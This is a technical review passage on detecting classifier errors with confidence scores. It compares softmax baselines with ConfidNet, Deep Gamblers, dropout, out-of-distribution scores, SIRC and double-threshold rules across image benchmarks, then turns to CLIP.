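Jaeger and colleagues built FD-Shifts to test confidence scores on the kinds of failure likely in a deployed image classifier. Their main finding was that none of the published methods they tested beat a softmax baseline across the whole range of failures.

They compared MSP with entropy, the largest logit, ConfidNet (a second network that predicts the softmax probability of the true class) and Deep Gamblers, which trains a network to abstain when its prediction is uncertain. They also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with different random parts switched off and averages the softmax outputs.

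Jaeger and colleagues trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on six image datasets. These were SVHN; CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100; iWildCam, photographs from automatic wildlife cameras; CAMELYON, microscope images of lymph-node tissue with or without tumours; and BREEDS, ImageNet photographs grouped into 13 broad classes. The team usually trained each network five times so that the ranking wouldn't depend on one lucky run. They then tested the confidence scores on ordinary held-out images and on altered or unfamiliar ones, such as photographs from new cameras, tissue from another hospital, and images with added noise or blur.

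Some methods beat MSP on particular datasets. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, AURC times 1,000 (lower is better) was 5.62 for MSP, 5.32 for ConfidNet and 5.23 for softmax averaged over dropout runs. The gains were much larger on ordinary CAMELYON images, with 10.1 for MSP, 5.04 for ConfidNet and 4.08 for Deep Gamblers. But ConfidNet did much worse than MSP on iWildCam, scoring 143 against 62.3.

ConfidNet was inconsistent, halving AURC on one dataset and more than doubling it on another, so MSP is the safer choice for someone who has to pick a score before seeing any data. Someone with labelled images from the task can do better by testing several scores on them.

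That advice works only if the test images resemble the ones the system will later process. Traub and colleagues rescored the benchmark's convolutional networks with AUGRC, which gives less weight to very confident errors than AURC does. The table shows some of their results, multiplied by 1,000.

| Test images | MSP | Softmax averaged over dropout runs | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.44 | 3.40 | 3.43 |
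| CIFAR-10 | 4.93 | 4.56 | 4.70 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 67.9 | 60.4 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.6 | 53.1 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 187 | 176 | 192 |
| BREEDS | 6.86 | 6.89 | 6.89 |
| iWildCam | 48.0 | 42.8 | 82.0 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 55.0 | 54.3 | 91.2 |
| CAMELYON | 8.13 | 5.64 | 4.36 |
| CAMELYON, new hospital | 91.3 | 95.1 | 86.1 |

ConfidNet beat MSP in five of the ten rows. Dropout averaging beat it in eight, so it came closest to a general improvement in this benchmark. However, it needs many runs per image. Averaging can also change the network's answers, so some of the gain may come from higher accuracy.

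A user who chose Deep Gamblers for its good results on familiar tissue would have been worse off at a new hospital than with the MSP baseline. On the original CAMELYON images, Deep Gamblers had an AUGRC of 3.46, less than half of MSP's. On tissue from the new hospital, its AUGRC was 124, against 91.3 for MSP. The change of hospital mattered far more than the choice of score, raising MSP's own AUGRC elevenfold.

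### How Deep Gamblers works

Deep Gamblers treats each classification as a bet. The network divides a stake of 1 among the classes and a reserve that it doesn't bet. Its return is

return = o × (share placed on the true class) + reserve

where o is a payoff that the developer chooses. Training maximises the average logarithm of the return, which punishes the network severely for losing nearly everything. After training, a large reserve means low confidence.

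Suppose there are ten classes and o is 3. If one class has a 90% chance of being right and the other nine share the rest equally, the best reserve is 0.15. If the leading class has only a 50% chance, the best reserve rises to 0.75. In these two cases, the reserve is larger when there is more doubt, as a measure of doubt should be.

But suppose that two classes each have a 50% chance of being right. The network can put half its stake on each and get back 1.5 times its stake whichever is right, which is better than keeping anything in reserve. A perfectly trained network would therefore have a reserve of zero for an answer that is wrong half the time.

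CAMELYON has only two classes, and Traub and colleagues used validation data to select a payoff of 6. Splitting the stake evenly between the classes would always return 3, while reserving all of it would return 1, so there is no benefit to reserving any of it. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, though, so differences between tiny reserves can still rank the images. The reserve was one of the best scores on ordinary CAMELYON images, which the betting argument can't explain.

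### Scores that round to 1

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can cause part of MSP's apparent weakness. Many programs compute softmax with 32-bit numbers, which are about 0.00000006 apart just below 1. If the top logit leads a single rival by more than about 17, MSP rounds to exactly 1. Two answers with leads of 18 and 30 then get the same score, although the exact formula would score the second one higher.

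A very confident network can produce many such ties. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic raised MSP's AUROC from 85.85% to 94.90% without changing the network or its answers. AUROC counts a tied pair as half, so the nine-point difference means that at least 18% of the pairs of one correct and one wrong answer had equal scores in 32-bit arithmetic.

The remedy is to convert the logits to 64-bit numbers *before* applying softmax. Converting the finished probabilities is too late, because the differences between them have already gone. With 64-bit numbers, the lead over a single rival has to reach about 37 before MSP rounds to 1. Another option is to avoid numbers near 1 altogether. If g_1, g_2 and so on are the gaps between the top logit and the others, then

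exp(−g_1) + exp(−g_2) + …

ranks answers in the same order as the exact MSP, with lower values meaning more confidence. A computer can store very small numbers much more precisely than numbers just below 1, so this sum separates the two answers in the example even in 32-bit arithmetic.

Nine points is more than most of the new methods in the earlier sections gained over MSP. A researcher who computes MSP carelessly for a very confident network could therefore credit a new score with an improvement that comes from avoiding ties. Scores that use the logits directly, such as the logit margin, would have this unfair advantage.

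### Which ImageNet classifiers rank their errors best

FD-Shifts mainly compares scores. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) kept MSP as the main score and found large differences among 523 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. The vision transformer ViT-L/16-384 had the highest AUROC, 88.5%. One vision transformer could classify 47% of the images with 99% accuracy, or 80% with 95% accuracy. EfficientNet-V2-XL, which Cattelan and Silva later repaired, had the lowest AUROC and couldn't reach 95% accuracy at any coverage.

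A classifier with higher overall accuracy and a better AURC can still fail to meet a user's accuracy target. EfficientNet-V2-XL beats ViT-B/32-SAM, a smaller transformer, on both measures. But a user who needs 95% accuracy could deploy only ViT-B/32-SAM, which stays above that level at every coverage below 50%.

Only some training recipes produced vision transformers that were good at flagging their own errors, and Galil and colleagues found no clear reason why. The amount of training data doesn't explain it, because one successful group used no extra data, and neither does heavy use of altered training images. Plex L, a large transformer pre-trained on four billion images and designed partly for reliable uncertainty, had an AUROC of 87.7%. Eighteen transformers trained on the much smaller ImageNet-21k did better, including two with only 22 million and 36 million parameters.

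The "SAM" in ViT-B/32-SAM stands for sharpness-aware minimisation, the method for finding flat minima that improved error ranking in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. It may partly explain this network's results, but other successful training recipes didn't use it.

Galil and colleagues compared training techniques using pairs of networks that differed only in the technique being tested. Knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the probabilities of a "teacher", helped most. It almost always raised the student's AUROC, even when the teacher had a much lower AUROC than the student. In one set of experiments, the students were slimmed-down copies of their teachers and still outperformed them. Extra training data and adversarial training gave smaller gains.

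Temperature scaling usually raised AUROC too. The networks that benefited tended to have a temperature below 1, while temperatures above 1 more often made the ranking worse. This fits Cattelan and Silva's finding that the most repairable networks had confidence scores that were too low. Scaling closed most of the gap between the worst and the mediocre families of networks, but the order of the families stayed about the same.

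Size and accuracy predicted error ranking poorly. Larger networks in the DLA family had a better AUROC but worse calibration, while larger networks in the XCiT family had a worse AUROC but better calibration. Better AUROC went with better calibration across 33 ResNet-family networks, but with worse calibration across 28 XCiT networks trained without distillation. A developer therefore can't assume that a larger or better-calibrated version of a network will be better at flagging its own mistakes.

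### Conflicting results on dropout

Monte Carlo dropout improved on MSP in most of the FD-Shifts tests, but Galil and colleagues found that it consistently lowered AUROC. The results may differ because the studies turned the dropout runs into a score in different ways. Galil and colleagues averaged 30 runs and used the entropy of the result, while the successful version in FD-Shifts used the largest averaged probability.

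Traub and colleagues tested both versions. On CIFAR-100, the largest averaged probability had an AUGRC of 53.1, better than plain MSP's 54.6, but the entropy of the same averages had a worse AUGRC of 56.6. Switching to entropy could therefore be enough to turn a gain over MSP into a loss. The choice of measure may also contribute, since AUGRC rewards any improvement in accuracy from averaging and AUROC doesn't.

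### Medical images

In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) tested nine confidence scores on six medical image datasets. Three datasets contain tiny images of colon tissue, kidney cells and abdominal organs. The others contain chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. The scores included MSP, DOCTOR, Trust Score, ConfidNet, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of three networks.

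Bernhardt and colleagues trained each network five times, always with dropout, and switched dropout on at test time only for the score that needs it, Monte Carlo dropout. This avoids a problem in many comparisons, where researchers train the network for Monte Carlo dropout with dropout and the network for MSP without it, which changes the classifier as well as the score.

No score consistently beat the softmax baseline. Repeating most of the comparison with two other network designs gave the same result, although ConfidNet and two other methods were left out because of the computation they required. Ensembles were more accurate than single networks on every dataset, but their AUROC for detecting errors wasn't consistently better.

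The scores were useful but far from good enough for a clinic. AUROC was above 75% on every dataset, but on most datasets, a threshold that raised false alarms on 20% of the correct answers still missed a large share of the errors.

Some of the evidence is weaker than the number of datasets suggests. The ultrasound collection has only 780 images, and a fifth of them were used for testing. At 74% accuracy, that means about 40 errors, too few to detect a modest difference between scores. The training and test images of colon tissue came from different clinical centres, so this dataset isn't purely a test of familiar inputs.

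Bernhardt and colleagues state that temperature scaling can't affect error detection, which is true for their two-class tasks but not for their four tasks with more classes.

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, also criticised Bernhardt and colleagues for judging the scores without counting how well each classifier avoids errors in the first place, and for not deliberately testing distribution shifts. The first criticism reflects the dispute over AUROC and AURC, since the study's measures give an ensemble no credit for making fewer errors.

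### Ensembles outside FD-Shifts

FD-Shifts didn't include ensembles, so its main finding doesn't cover one of the strongest alternatives to a single network's MSP. *What classifiers know what they don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared eight training methods, including ensembles, and six measures of uncertainty on UIMNET, an ImageNet-scale image test bed. The two best options were ensembles and MIMO, a single network that learns to process several inputs at once and so behaves like several networks at test time.

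This agrees with the gains that Moon and colleagues and Rabanser found on smaller images, but less well with the medical results. Differences in accuracy explain some of the disagreement, because ensembles usually make fewer errors. How the ensemble is built also matters. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tested a low-compute version in which five final layers share the same frozen features. Its AUROC was 85.4%, compared with 85.1% for a single final layer. Networks that share nearly all of their parts probably make nearly the same mistakes, so averaging them corrects little.

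### Does the finding still hold?

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Steinmetz, Frouin and colleagues (2026) compared confidence scores on medical images under distribution shift and found that none performed best in every setting.

The same paper's own tests on four convolutional networks show how little separates the leading scores on unaltered images. The table gives AUROC.

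| Score | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Landscapes | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.3% | 95.0% | 89.2% | 77.8% |
| Logit margin | 88.3% | 95.0% | 89.1% | 77.3% |
| Entropy | 87.3% | 94.0% | 88.4% | 78.2% |
| Largest logit | 81.3% | 91.0% | 72.2% | 77.3% |

The AUROCs of MSP, the margin and entropy are within about one point of each other on every dataset, while MSP's AUROC varies by 17 points between datasets. The choice among good scores mattered much less here than the difficulty of the images. A poor choice could still lower AUROC considerably, as the largest logit did on landscapes.

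The stronger claim, that nothing can reliably improve on MSP, now looks doubtful. Cattelan and Silva's normalised logit, with MSP as a fallback, improved on MSP for most of the ImageNet networks they tested, and Shin and Kim's CANARY was almost never worse than MSP. Both methods use held-out data to set how far they depart from MSP for each network, whereas a fixed formula has to suit every network.

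However, these results don't overturn the findings of FD-Shifts. They come from networks trained on ImageNet, and neither method has been tested on the full mix of wildlife, tissue and small-image datasets on which ConfidNet and Deep Gamblers performed inconsistently.

### Finding out why a score fails

A benchmark can show that ConfidNet did badly on iWildCam, but not why. Its second network may have had too few examples of some rare species, or the settings that worked on other datasets may have been wrong for this one. These problems would need different remedies, but the AURC doesn't distinguish between them.

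In any large comparison, some methods may be poorly tuned. Bernhardt and colleagues tested DUQ, which measures how far an image's features are from the centre of each class, but on two datasets they couldn't find settings that made it competitive. On breast ultrasound, its accuracy was 56%, against 74% for the ordinary network, so its results there are weak evidence of whether distance from a class centre is a good confidence score.

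Bernhardt and colleagues investigated why Trust Score, which compares distances to training examples of different classes, did poorly on kidney cells and chest X-rays but well on the other datasets. When they plotted the networks' features, the classes overlapped more on those two datasets. Overlap is a plausible cause because the score depends on nearby examples belonging to the right class, but two poor results out of six are weak evidence, and the datasets differ in many other ways.

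Stronger evidence comes from changing one thing at a time, as Xia and colleagues did with label smoothing. Galil and colleagues did something similar for distillation, using matched pairs. Their comparison is good evidence that distillation helps, but the reason is unknown, so it is hard to predict when it will stop helping.

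## Misclassified inputs and unfamiliar inputs tested together

Any answer a classifier gives to an input from an unknown class is wrong, so its confidence score should be low, just as it should be when the classifier mislabels an input from a known class. Researchers have designed many scores to detect inputs from unknown classes, which are called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, but several popular ones are worse than maximum softmax probability (MSP) at detecting misclassifications.

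### Two rules for rejecting an input

Chow's rule compares the known classes with each other, and doesn't consider whether the input resembles any of them.

The best rule for OOD detection makes the opposite choice. Suppose a share π of all inputs is familiar. Let p(x | in) be the density of familiar inputs at x, meaning how common inputs like x are among them, and let p(x | out) be the density of unfamiliar inputs. If rejecting a familiar input and accepting an unfamiliar one are equally bad, the rule that makes the fewest mistakes, as Zhu and colleagues state it, is

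accept if p(x | in) / p(x | out) > (1 − π) / π.

Accepting inputs like x causes mistakes in proportion to (1 − π) × p(x | out), and rejecting them causes mistakes in proportion to π × p(x | in). The rule selects whichever action causes fewer mistakes, and it doesn't depend on the probabilities of the individual classes.

A one-dimensional example shows how far apart the two rules can be. Suppose each input is a single number. Two equally common classes, A and B, have bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions centred on −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Unfamiliar inputs make up half the total and are spread evenly between −10 and 10. A perfectly trained classifier answers "B" for any positive number, with

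MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−4x)).

The classifier is wrong on 2.3% of familiar inputs. About 94% of these errors lie between −1 and 1, where the classes overlap, although only 16% of familiar inputs do. MSP is lowest there, so it finds the errors well. But it keeps rising as x moves away from both classes:

| x | MSP | Density ratio | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.08 | 26% |
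| 2 | 0.9997 | 3.99 | 80% |
| 5 | above 0.9999 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 8 | above 0.9999 | 0.00000006 | almost 0% |

When half the inputs are unfamiliar, the OOD rule accepts inputs whose ratio is above 1. It therefore accepts the input at 0, where the classifier does no better than chance, and rejects the one at 8, where MSP is very close to 1. An MSP threshold that rejects the input at 0 would accept the one at 8.

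The two rules would agree on the input at 0 if unfamiliar inputs made up 60% of the total, because the OOD rule would then accept only inputs with a ratio above 1.5 and would reject this one too. Zhu and colleagues use this overlap between the classes to explain why MSP is a reasonable baseline for both tasks, even though it fails on inputs far outside the classes.

The last column of the table combines the two rules. An answer can be right only if the input is familiar, so

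chance of a right answer = chance that the input is familiar × q(x)

where q(x) is the chance that the answer is right if the input is familiar. This would be the ideal score for a user who considers all wrong answers equally bad. But computing it requires knowing how common unfamiliar inputs will be and what they will look like, and users rarely know either in advance.

### OOD scores tested on ordinary errors

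Zhu and colleagues tested several OOD methods on familiar inputs, including these three:

- The energy score is log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)), where z_1 to z_K are the logits. It is high when at least one logit is large.
- ODIN divides the logits by a temperature and nudges each image toward its predicted class before computing MSP. The nudge tends to raise the confidence of familiar images more than that of unfamiliar ones.
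- LogitNorm changes the training. It rescales the logits to a fixed overall size, so that the network can't lower its loss just by making them all larger.

The table gives AUROC for a ResNet110 network trained on CIFAR-100. For errors, AUROC measures how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones on CIFAR-100 images. For unfamiliar images, it measures how well the scores separate all CIFAR-100 test images from those in another collection, averaged over six collections.

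| Method | Errors | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.91% | 74.21% |
| LogitNorm | 79.56% | 82.50% |
| Largest logit | 77.73% | 76.61% |
| Energy | 76.80% | 76.43% |
| ODIN | 68.95% | 76.55% |

Every alternative was better than MSP at detecting unfamiliar images but worse at detecting errors. MSP's advantage on errors also appeared with the other two networks and on CIFAR-10. LogitNorm changes the classifier, lowering its accuracy here from 73.3% to 71.7%, so its errors differ from the ordinary network's. The other methods use the same frozen network as MSP.

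Energy is a poor guide to errors. Suppose a network gives one photograph the logits 10 for "cat", 10 for "dog" and 0 for "frog", and gives another 9, 0 and 0. The energy scores are 10.7 and 9.0, so the first photograph ranks higher, even though "cat" and "dog" are tied. The first photograph's MSP is only 0.50, while the second's is almost 1.

Energy doesn't necessarily measure familiarity either. Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities, so ordinary training leaves the energy partly undetermined. In the Gaussian example, a network with logits of −2x and 2x has perfect softmax probabilities, but its energy is 4 at x = 2 and 16 at x = 8. Energy would therefore rank x = 8 as more familiar than x = 2, even though x = 8 is far more unusual.

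ODIN's weakness may come from its recommended temperature of 1,000. At that temperature, MSP reflects little more than the average gap between the top logit and the others. With 100 classes, a single logit close to the top one hardly changes that average, even though it is often the best sign of an error.

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that a score can improve on a standard OOD test by giving errors higher confidence, because the test counts misclassified familiar images as inliers. With a ResNet-50 and unfamiliar photographs of plants and animals, energy beat MSP on this test but was no better at separating the unfamiliar photographs from correctly classified images. The improvement came from giving errors scores closer to those of correct answers, which makes misclassifications harder to detect.

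### Misclassified images as stand-ins

Unfamiliar inputs are hard to collect in advance, but a network misclassifies some examples in any labelled validation set. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), DeVries and Taylor used these misclassified examples to choose a threshold for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Their score comes from an extra output, c, between 0 and 1. During training, a low c gives the network a hint by mixing the true label into its answer:

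adjusted probability = c × network's probability + (1 − c) × true label

where the true label is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The loss is

−log(adjusted probability of the true class) − λ × log(c)

and its second term makes hints costly. Suppose λ is 1 and the network gives the true class a probability of 0.2. Without a hint, the loss is 1.61. With c = 0.5, the adjusted probability is 0.6 and the loss falls to 1.20, so the hint is worth its cost. If the network already gives the true class 0.9, the same hint raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.74. The network can therefore reduce its loss by learning which images it is likely to get wrong. There are no hints after training, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes c as a score for both errors and OOD inputs.

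During training, c often drifted to 1 for every image, so DeVries and Taylor kept adjusting λ to hold the total penalty for hints near a fixed value. They gave hints on only half the images, because otherwise the network could rely on hints instead of learning difficult cases. A network that memorised every training image would have no mistakes to learn from, so they also cropped, flipped and partly masked the images.

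To test misclassified CIFAR-10 images as stand-ins for out-of-distribution (OOD) images, they chose one threshold using the stand-ins and another using real OOD images. The table gives the detection error, which is the average of the share of familiar images rejected and the share of unfamiliar images accepted.

| Network | MSP, OOD images | MSP, stand-ins | Learned score, OOD images | Learned score, stand-ins |
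|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 11.6% | 11.8% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| WRN-28-10 | 12.4% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| VGG13 | 11.7% | 12.3% | 9.1% | 10.8% |

The stand-ins raised the error by less than two points. They always produced a higher threshold than the real OOD images did, so the detector rejected more familiar images but was less likely to accept unfamiliar ones.

A single confidence score can flag both misclassified and unfamiliar inputs only if it is low for both. In the Gaussian example, the errors lie between the classes, and an MSP threshold chosen from them would still accept the input at 8. The learned score also lost its advantage with DenseNet, where MSP did better once both thresholds were chosen using stand-ins.

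DeVries and Taylor didn't report how well c ranked errors on familiar images. Jaeger and colleagues later tested this in FD-Shifts. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, c had an AURC (times 1,000) of 5.22, slightly better than MSP's 5.62. It was worse than MSP on the other five datasets, scoring 91.3 against MSP's 70.2 on CIFAR-100 and 33.8 against 10.1 on CAMELYON, the lymph-node images.

### Should one test cover both?

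Jaeger and colleagues argue that a deployed system should catch any wrong answer, whatever its cause. Many papers on OOD detection state this goal but test whether a score can identify outliers instead. Jaeger and colleagues accept testing for outliers in problems such as anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier to check. When there is a classifier, they want researchers to test whether the score identifies its actual failures.

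FD-Shifts doesn't fully test misclassified and unfamiliar inputs together. In its tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues remove the familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, to keep the focus on the new classes. These tests therefore don't penalize a confidence score for missing ordinary errors. Xia and Bouganis keep both kinds of input in the same test and count each as a failure. They see no need to tell an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one if the user should reject both.

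The opposing argument is that the two failures have different causes and need separate scores. The FD-Shifts results give this some support. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from the average features of each class, allowing for their spread. For a vision transformer trained on house numbers, it had a better (lower) AURC than MSP when the unfamiliar inputs were CIFAR-10 photographs (48.8 against 52.7), but a worse one on ordinary house numbers (5.21 against 4.02).

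Zhu and colleagues found a similar split when they trained ResNet110 on CIFAR-100 with FMFP, their method for finding flat minima. Compared with ordinary training, FMFP made MSP better at detecting errors but lowered its AUROC on unfamiliar images from 74.2% to 72.9%. Using energy instead of MSP raised that AUROC to 80.2%, so the same network could support both tasks, but only with a different score for each.

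A given pair of scores may not distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, though, even if the causes differ. In theory, the repeated runs of Monte Carlo dropout can separate the two: an input is probably ambiguous if each run's prediction is uncertain, and probably unfamiliar if the runs make confident but conflicting predictions. Jaeger and colleagues expected disagreement between runs to work better on new classes, but it didn't. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with house numbers as the new class, disagreement had an AURC of 453, while the average uncertainty of the runs had 429 (lower is better).

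Separating how to judge a system from how to build one resolves much of the dispute. If all wrong answers are equally harmful, a single test should count them all, and one final score is enough in principle. But the formula for the chance of a right answer multiplies two quantities, and MSP estimates only one. A user who plans to handle misclassified and unfamiliar inputs differently, perhaps by retaking a blurred photograph but adding a new class for an unfamiliar animal, also needs to know which quantity was low.

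### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis built SIRC to add a signal of unfamiliarity to a softmax score without making it worse at finding errors. In the version based on MSP, the combined score is

SIRC = −(1 − MSP) × (1 + exp(−b × (s − a)))

where s is a second score that is lower for unfamiliar inputs. One choice of s is the negative size of the residual, the part of the features that remains after removing the main directions, as in CANARY. They set a to three standard deviations below the average s of familiar images, and b to one divided by the standard deviation.

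These settings make the second score matter only when it is unusually low. For an image with an average s, the bracket on the right is 1.05, so SIRC ranks these images almost exactly as MSP does. The bracket rises to 2 when s is three standard deviations below the average and to 8.4 when it is five below. Suppose an image with an average s has an MSP of 0.90, and an image with s five standard deviations below the average has an MSP of 0.97. SIRC scores them −0.105 and −0.252, so the second image ranks lower despite its higher MSP.

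The main tests used ImageNet-200, which consists of 200 ImageNet classes, and nine collections of unfamiliar images. The table gives the share of each group that a ResNet-50 accepts when the threshold is set to keep 95% of correct answers, so lower is better. ViM is an OOD score that adds the residual to the energy.

| Score | Errors | Similar ImageNet classes | Random noise | Average of nine collections |
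|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1% | 59.7% | 56.8% | 43.3% |
| Entropy | 54.1% | 58.5% | 51.6% | 38.2% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 68.7% | 29.1% | 35.3% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 80.3% | 0.3% | 38.1% |
| SIRC, MSP and residual | 52.1% | 60.0% | 11.0% | 35.0% |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 54.0% | 58.9% | 4.9% | 30.1% |

SIRC detected errors about as well as the softmax score it started from and rejected many more unfamiliar images on average, but it barely improved the rejection of unfamiliar classes that resembled the known ones. ViM nearly always rejected noise but was much worse than MSP at detecting errors and unfamiliar classes similar to the known ones.

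The residual can also be worse than guessing, as it was on frames from colonoscopy videos. Adding it to energy in ViM raised the share of accepted frames from 14% to 45%, but adding it to entropy in SIRC raised the share only from 17.6% to 18.1%.

The best score depends on which inputs the user expects. Xia and Bouganis varied the share of unfamiliar images and the relative penalty for accepting them. MSP did best when misclassified familiar images accounted for most of the total penalty, but SIRC overtook it as unfamiliar images became more common or the penalty for accepting them rose.

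Because SIRC multiplies 1 − MSP, it barely changes the score when MSP is almost exactly 1. In the Gaussian example, suppose the second score is the negative distance from zero. At x = 8, SIRC multiplies 1 − MSP by about 25, but 1 − MSP is only about 10⁻¹⁴, so the input still gets a higher SIRC score than a typical member of class B.

A later test also found that SIRC doesn't always improve on MSP. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of SIRC on mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar images. All four had a better AURC than MSP with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, but a worse one with DeiT-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet. The original tests of SIRC used only convolutional networks.

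### Two scores with two thresholds

Li and colleagues keep the scores separate and accept an answer only if an OOD score is above one threshold and a confidence score is above another. In the Gaussian example, a user could require an MSP of at least 0.9 and a distance from zero of at most 4. This rule would reject the inputs at 0, 5 and 8 and accept the one at 2.

They also proposed two measures for such rules. The first, DS-F1 (DS for "double scoring"), starts with

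precision = accepted correct answers / all accepted inputs

recall = accepted correct answers / all familiar inputs

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and takes the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. Suppose a test has 100 familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones, and a rule accepts 70 correct answers, 5 errors and 15 unfamiliar images. Precision is 70/90, recall is 70/100 and F1 is 0.74. With twice as many unfamiliar images and the same acceptance rates, F1 would fall to 0.68, so results from tests with different mixtures aren't comparable.

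The second measure, DS-AURC, extends AURC. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, which is the share of familiar images accepted. At each coverage, DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest selective risk. Accepted errors and accepted unfamiliar images both count toward this risk.

A joint measure can rank two networks when the results of separate tests conflict. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, made a ResNet-18 slightly more accurate on CIFAR-100 and better at detecting handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but worse at separating its own errors from its correct predictions by confidence. The network trained without CutMix scored better on both joint measures.

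Li and colleagues report that two scores consistently outperform one, but two scores can't do worse under their measures. They choose the best thresholds using the test labels, and setting one threshold low enough to accept every input leaves a rule that uses only the other score. Even pairing MSP with itself, which adds no information, improved AURC (times 1,000) from 202.6 to 202.4 in one test and from 368.1 to 367.6 in another.

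The size of the improvement is more informative, so the next table compares MSP alone with MSP plus the best of 18 other scores, using DS-AURC times 1,000. Near unfamiliar images come from classes similar to the known ones, and far images are more obviously different. For example, the near images for CIFAR-100 include CIFAR-10 photographs, and the far ones include handwritten digits.

| Network | Unfamiliar images | MSP alone | MSP plus best second score | Reduction |
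|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | near | 202.4 | 196.5 | 3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | far | 367.6 | 313.1 | 15% |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | near | 241.4 | 226.2 | 6% |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | far | 98.1 | 77.3 | 21% |

A second score helped much more with far images than with near ones. Choosing the best of 18 on the test results probably exaggerates all four reductions, but it doesn't obviously favour the far images. DS-F1 improved by at most about two points.

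In a fairer test, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds in advance. They combined MSP with ReAct, an OOD method that limits unusually large feature values, and set the thresholds on CIFAR-100 validation images mixed with CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 test images mixed with handwritten digits, F1 was 24.4% for MSP alone, 24.9% for ReAct alone and 26.0% for both together. The best thresholds for the test data would have raised the combined F1 to 31.9%, a much larger gain than came from adding a second score.

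### SURE+

Li and colleagues developed SURE+, a training recipe for classifiers that face both kinds of failure. The network trains on blended images and images with strong pixel-level distortions. The recipe also uses a variant of sharpness-aware minimisation and a running average of the network's weights. It doesn't require a particular confidence score, so a user can still rank answers by MSP or apply the double rule.

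For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, SURE+ raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With MSP alone, it cut DS-AURC by 14% on the near mixture and 15% on the far one. Adding the best second score cut DS-AURC by a further 3% on the near mixture and 19% on the far one. The training recipe helped about equally with near and far images, and the extra gain on far images came from the second score. Since DS-AURC also falls as accuracy rises, part of the recipe's benefit comes from making fewer errors.

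Li and colleagues state that every component contributes, but two of the steps in their results worsened DS-AURC on the far mixture. Replacing the earlier method of averaging weights with a running average raised it from 352 to 420, and recomputing the network's internal normalisation brought it back down to 356. The new variant of sharpness-aware minimisation then raised it to 368. Adding the distorted images lowered it to 314, which accounts for most of the improvement on distant inputs.

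The results were also mixed for DINOv3 ViT-L/16, a much larger network, fine-tuned on ImageNet. SURE+ had the best accuracy, 88.5%, and its best pairing of scores had the lowest DS-AURC on the far mixture. On the near mixture, its best DS-AURC was 144.7, but a simpler recipe that used only one kind of image distortion, PixMix, reached 139.8 with the Mahalanobis distance as the second score.

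## Language and multimodal models choosing among fixed answers

The image classifiers in the earlier sections learned a fixed list of classes during training, but many newer models receive the list as text when someone uses them. A vision-language model can sort photographs into classes it wasn't trained to recognise, and a language model can answer multiple-choice questions it has never seen. Misclassification detection works as before if the list is fixed and one answer is right.

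### Comparing an image with text

CLIP, the vision-language model in most of these studies, has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. It learned from 400 million captioned images to give matching images and texts similar lists. To classify a photograph, the user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the class whose prompt has the list most similar to the photograph's.

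If s_k is the similarity for class k and T is the temperature, the softmax probability is

p_k = exp(s_k / T) / (exp(s_1 / T) + … + exp(s_K / T))

and MSP is the largest of these. Suppose the similarities are 0.30 for "cat", 0.28 for "dog" and 0.20 for "frog". With T = 0.01, MSP is 0.88. With T = 1 it is 0.35, barely above the 0.33 that three equal similarities would give.

The temperature doesn't change CLIP's answers, but it strongly affects how well a confidence score identifies the wrong ones. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 81.0% for MSP on ImageNet at a temperature of 0.01. Maximum concept matching, an OOD score that normally uses the same formula with a temperature of 1, reached only 69.7%. As with ODIN, the high temperature makes the score insensitive to a single competing answer that is nearly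 as likely.

MSP was again the best of the simple scores. Its AUROC averaged 82.2% over ten datasets of specialised images, such as flowers, aircraft and textures, compared with 81.8% for DOCTOR, 80.4% for entropy and 59.4% for energy.

### What changes when prompts define the classes

With CLIP, confidence depends on the list of classes as well as the image. If the user adds "lynx" to the list in the example above, and "lynx" has a similarity of 0.29, the answer is still "cat" but MSP falls from 0.88 to 0.67. The correctness label can change too, because "cat" may be the best answer on the short list and wrong on the longer one. A threshold chosen for one list may therefore not suit another.

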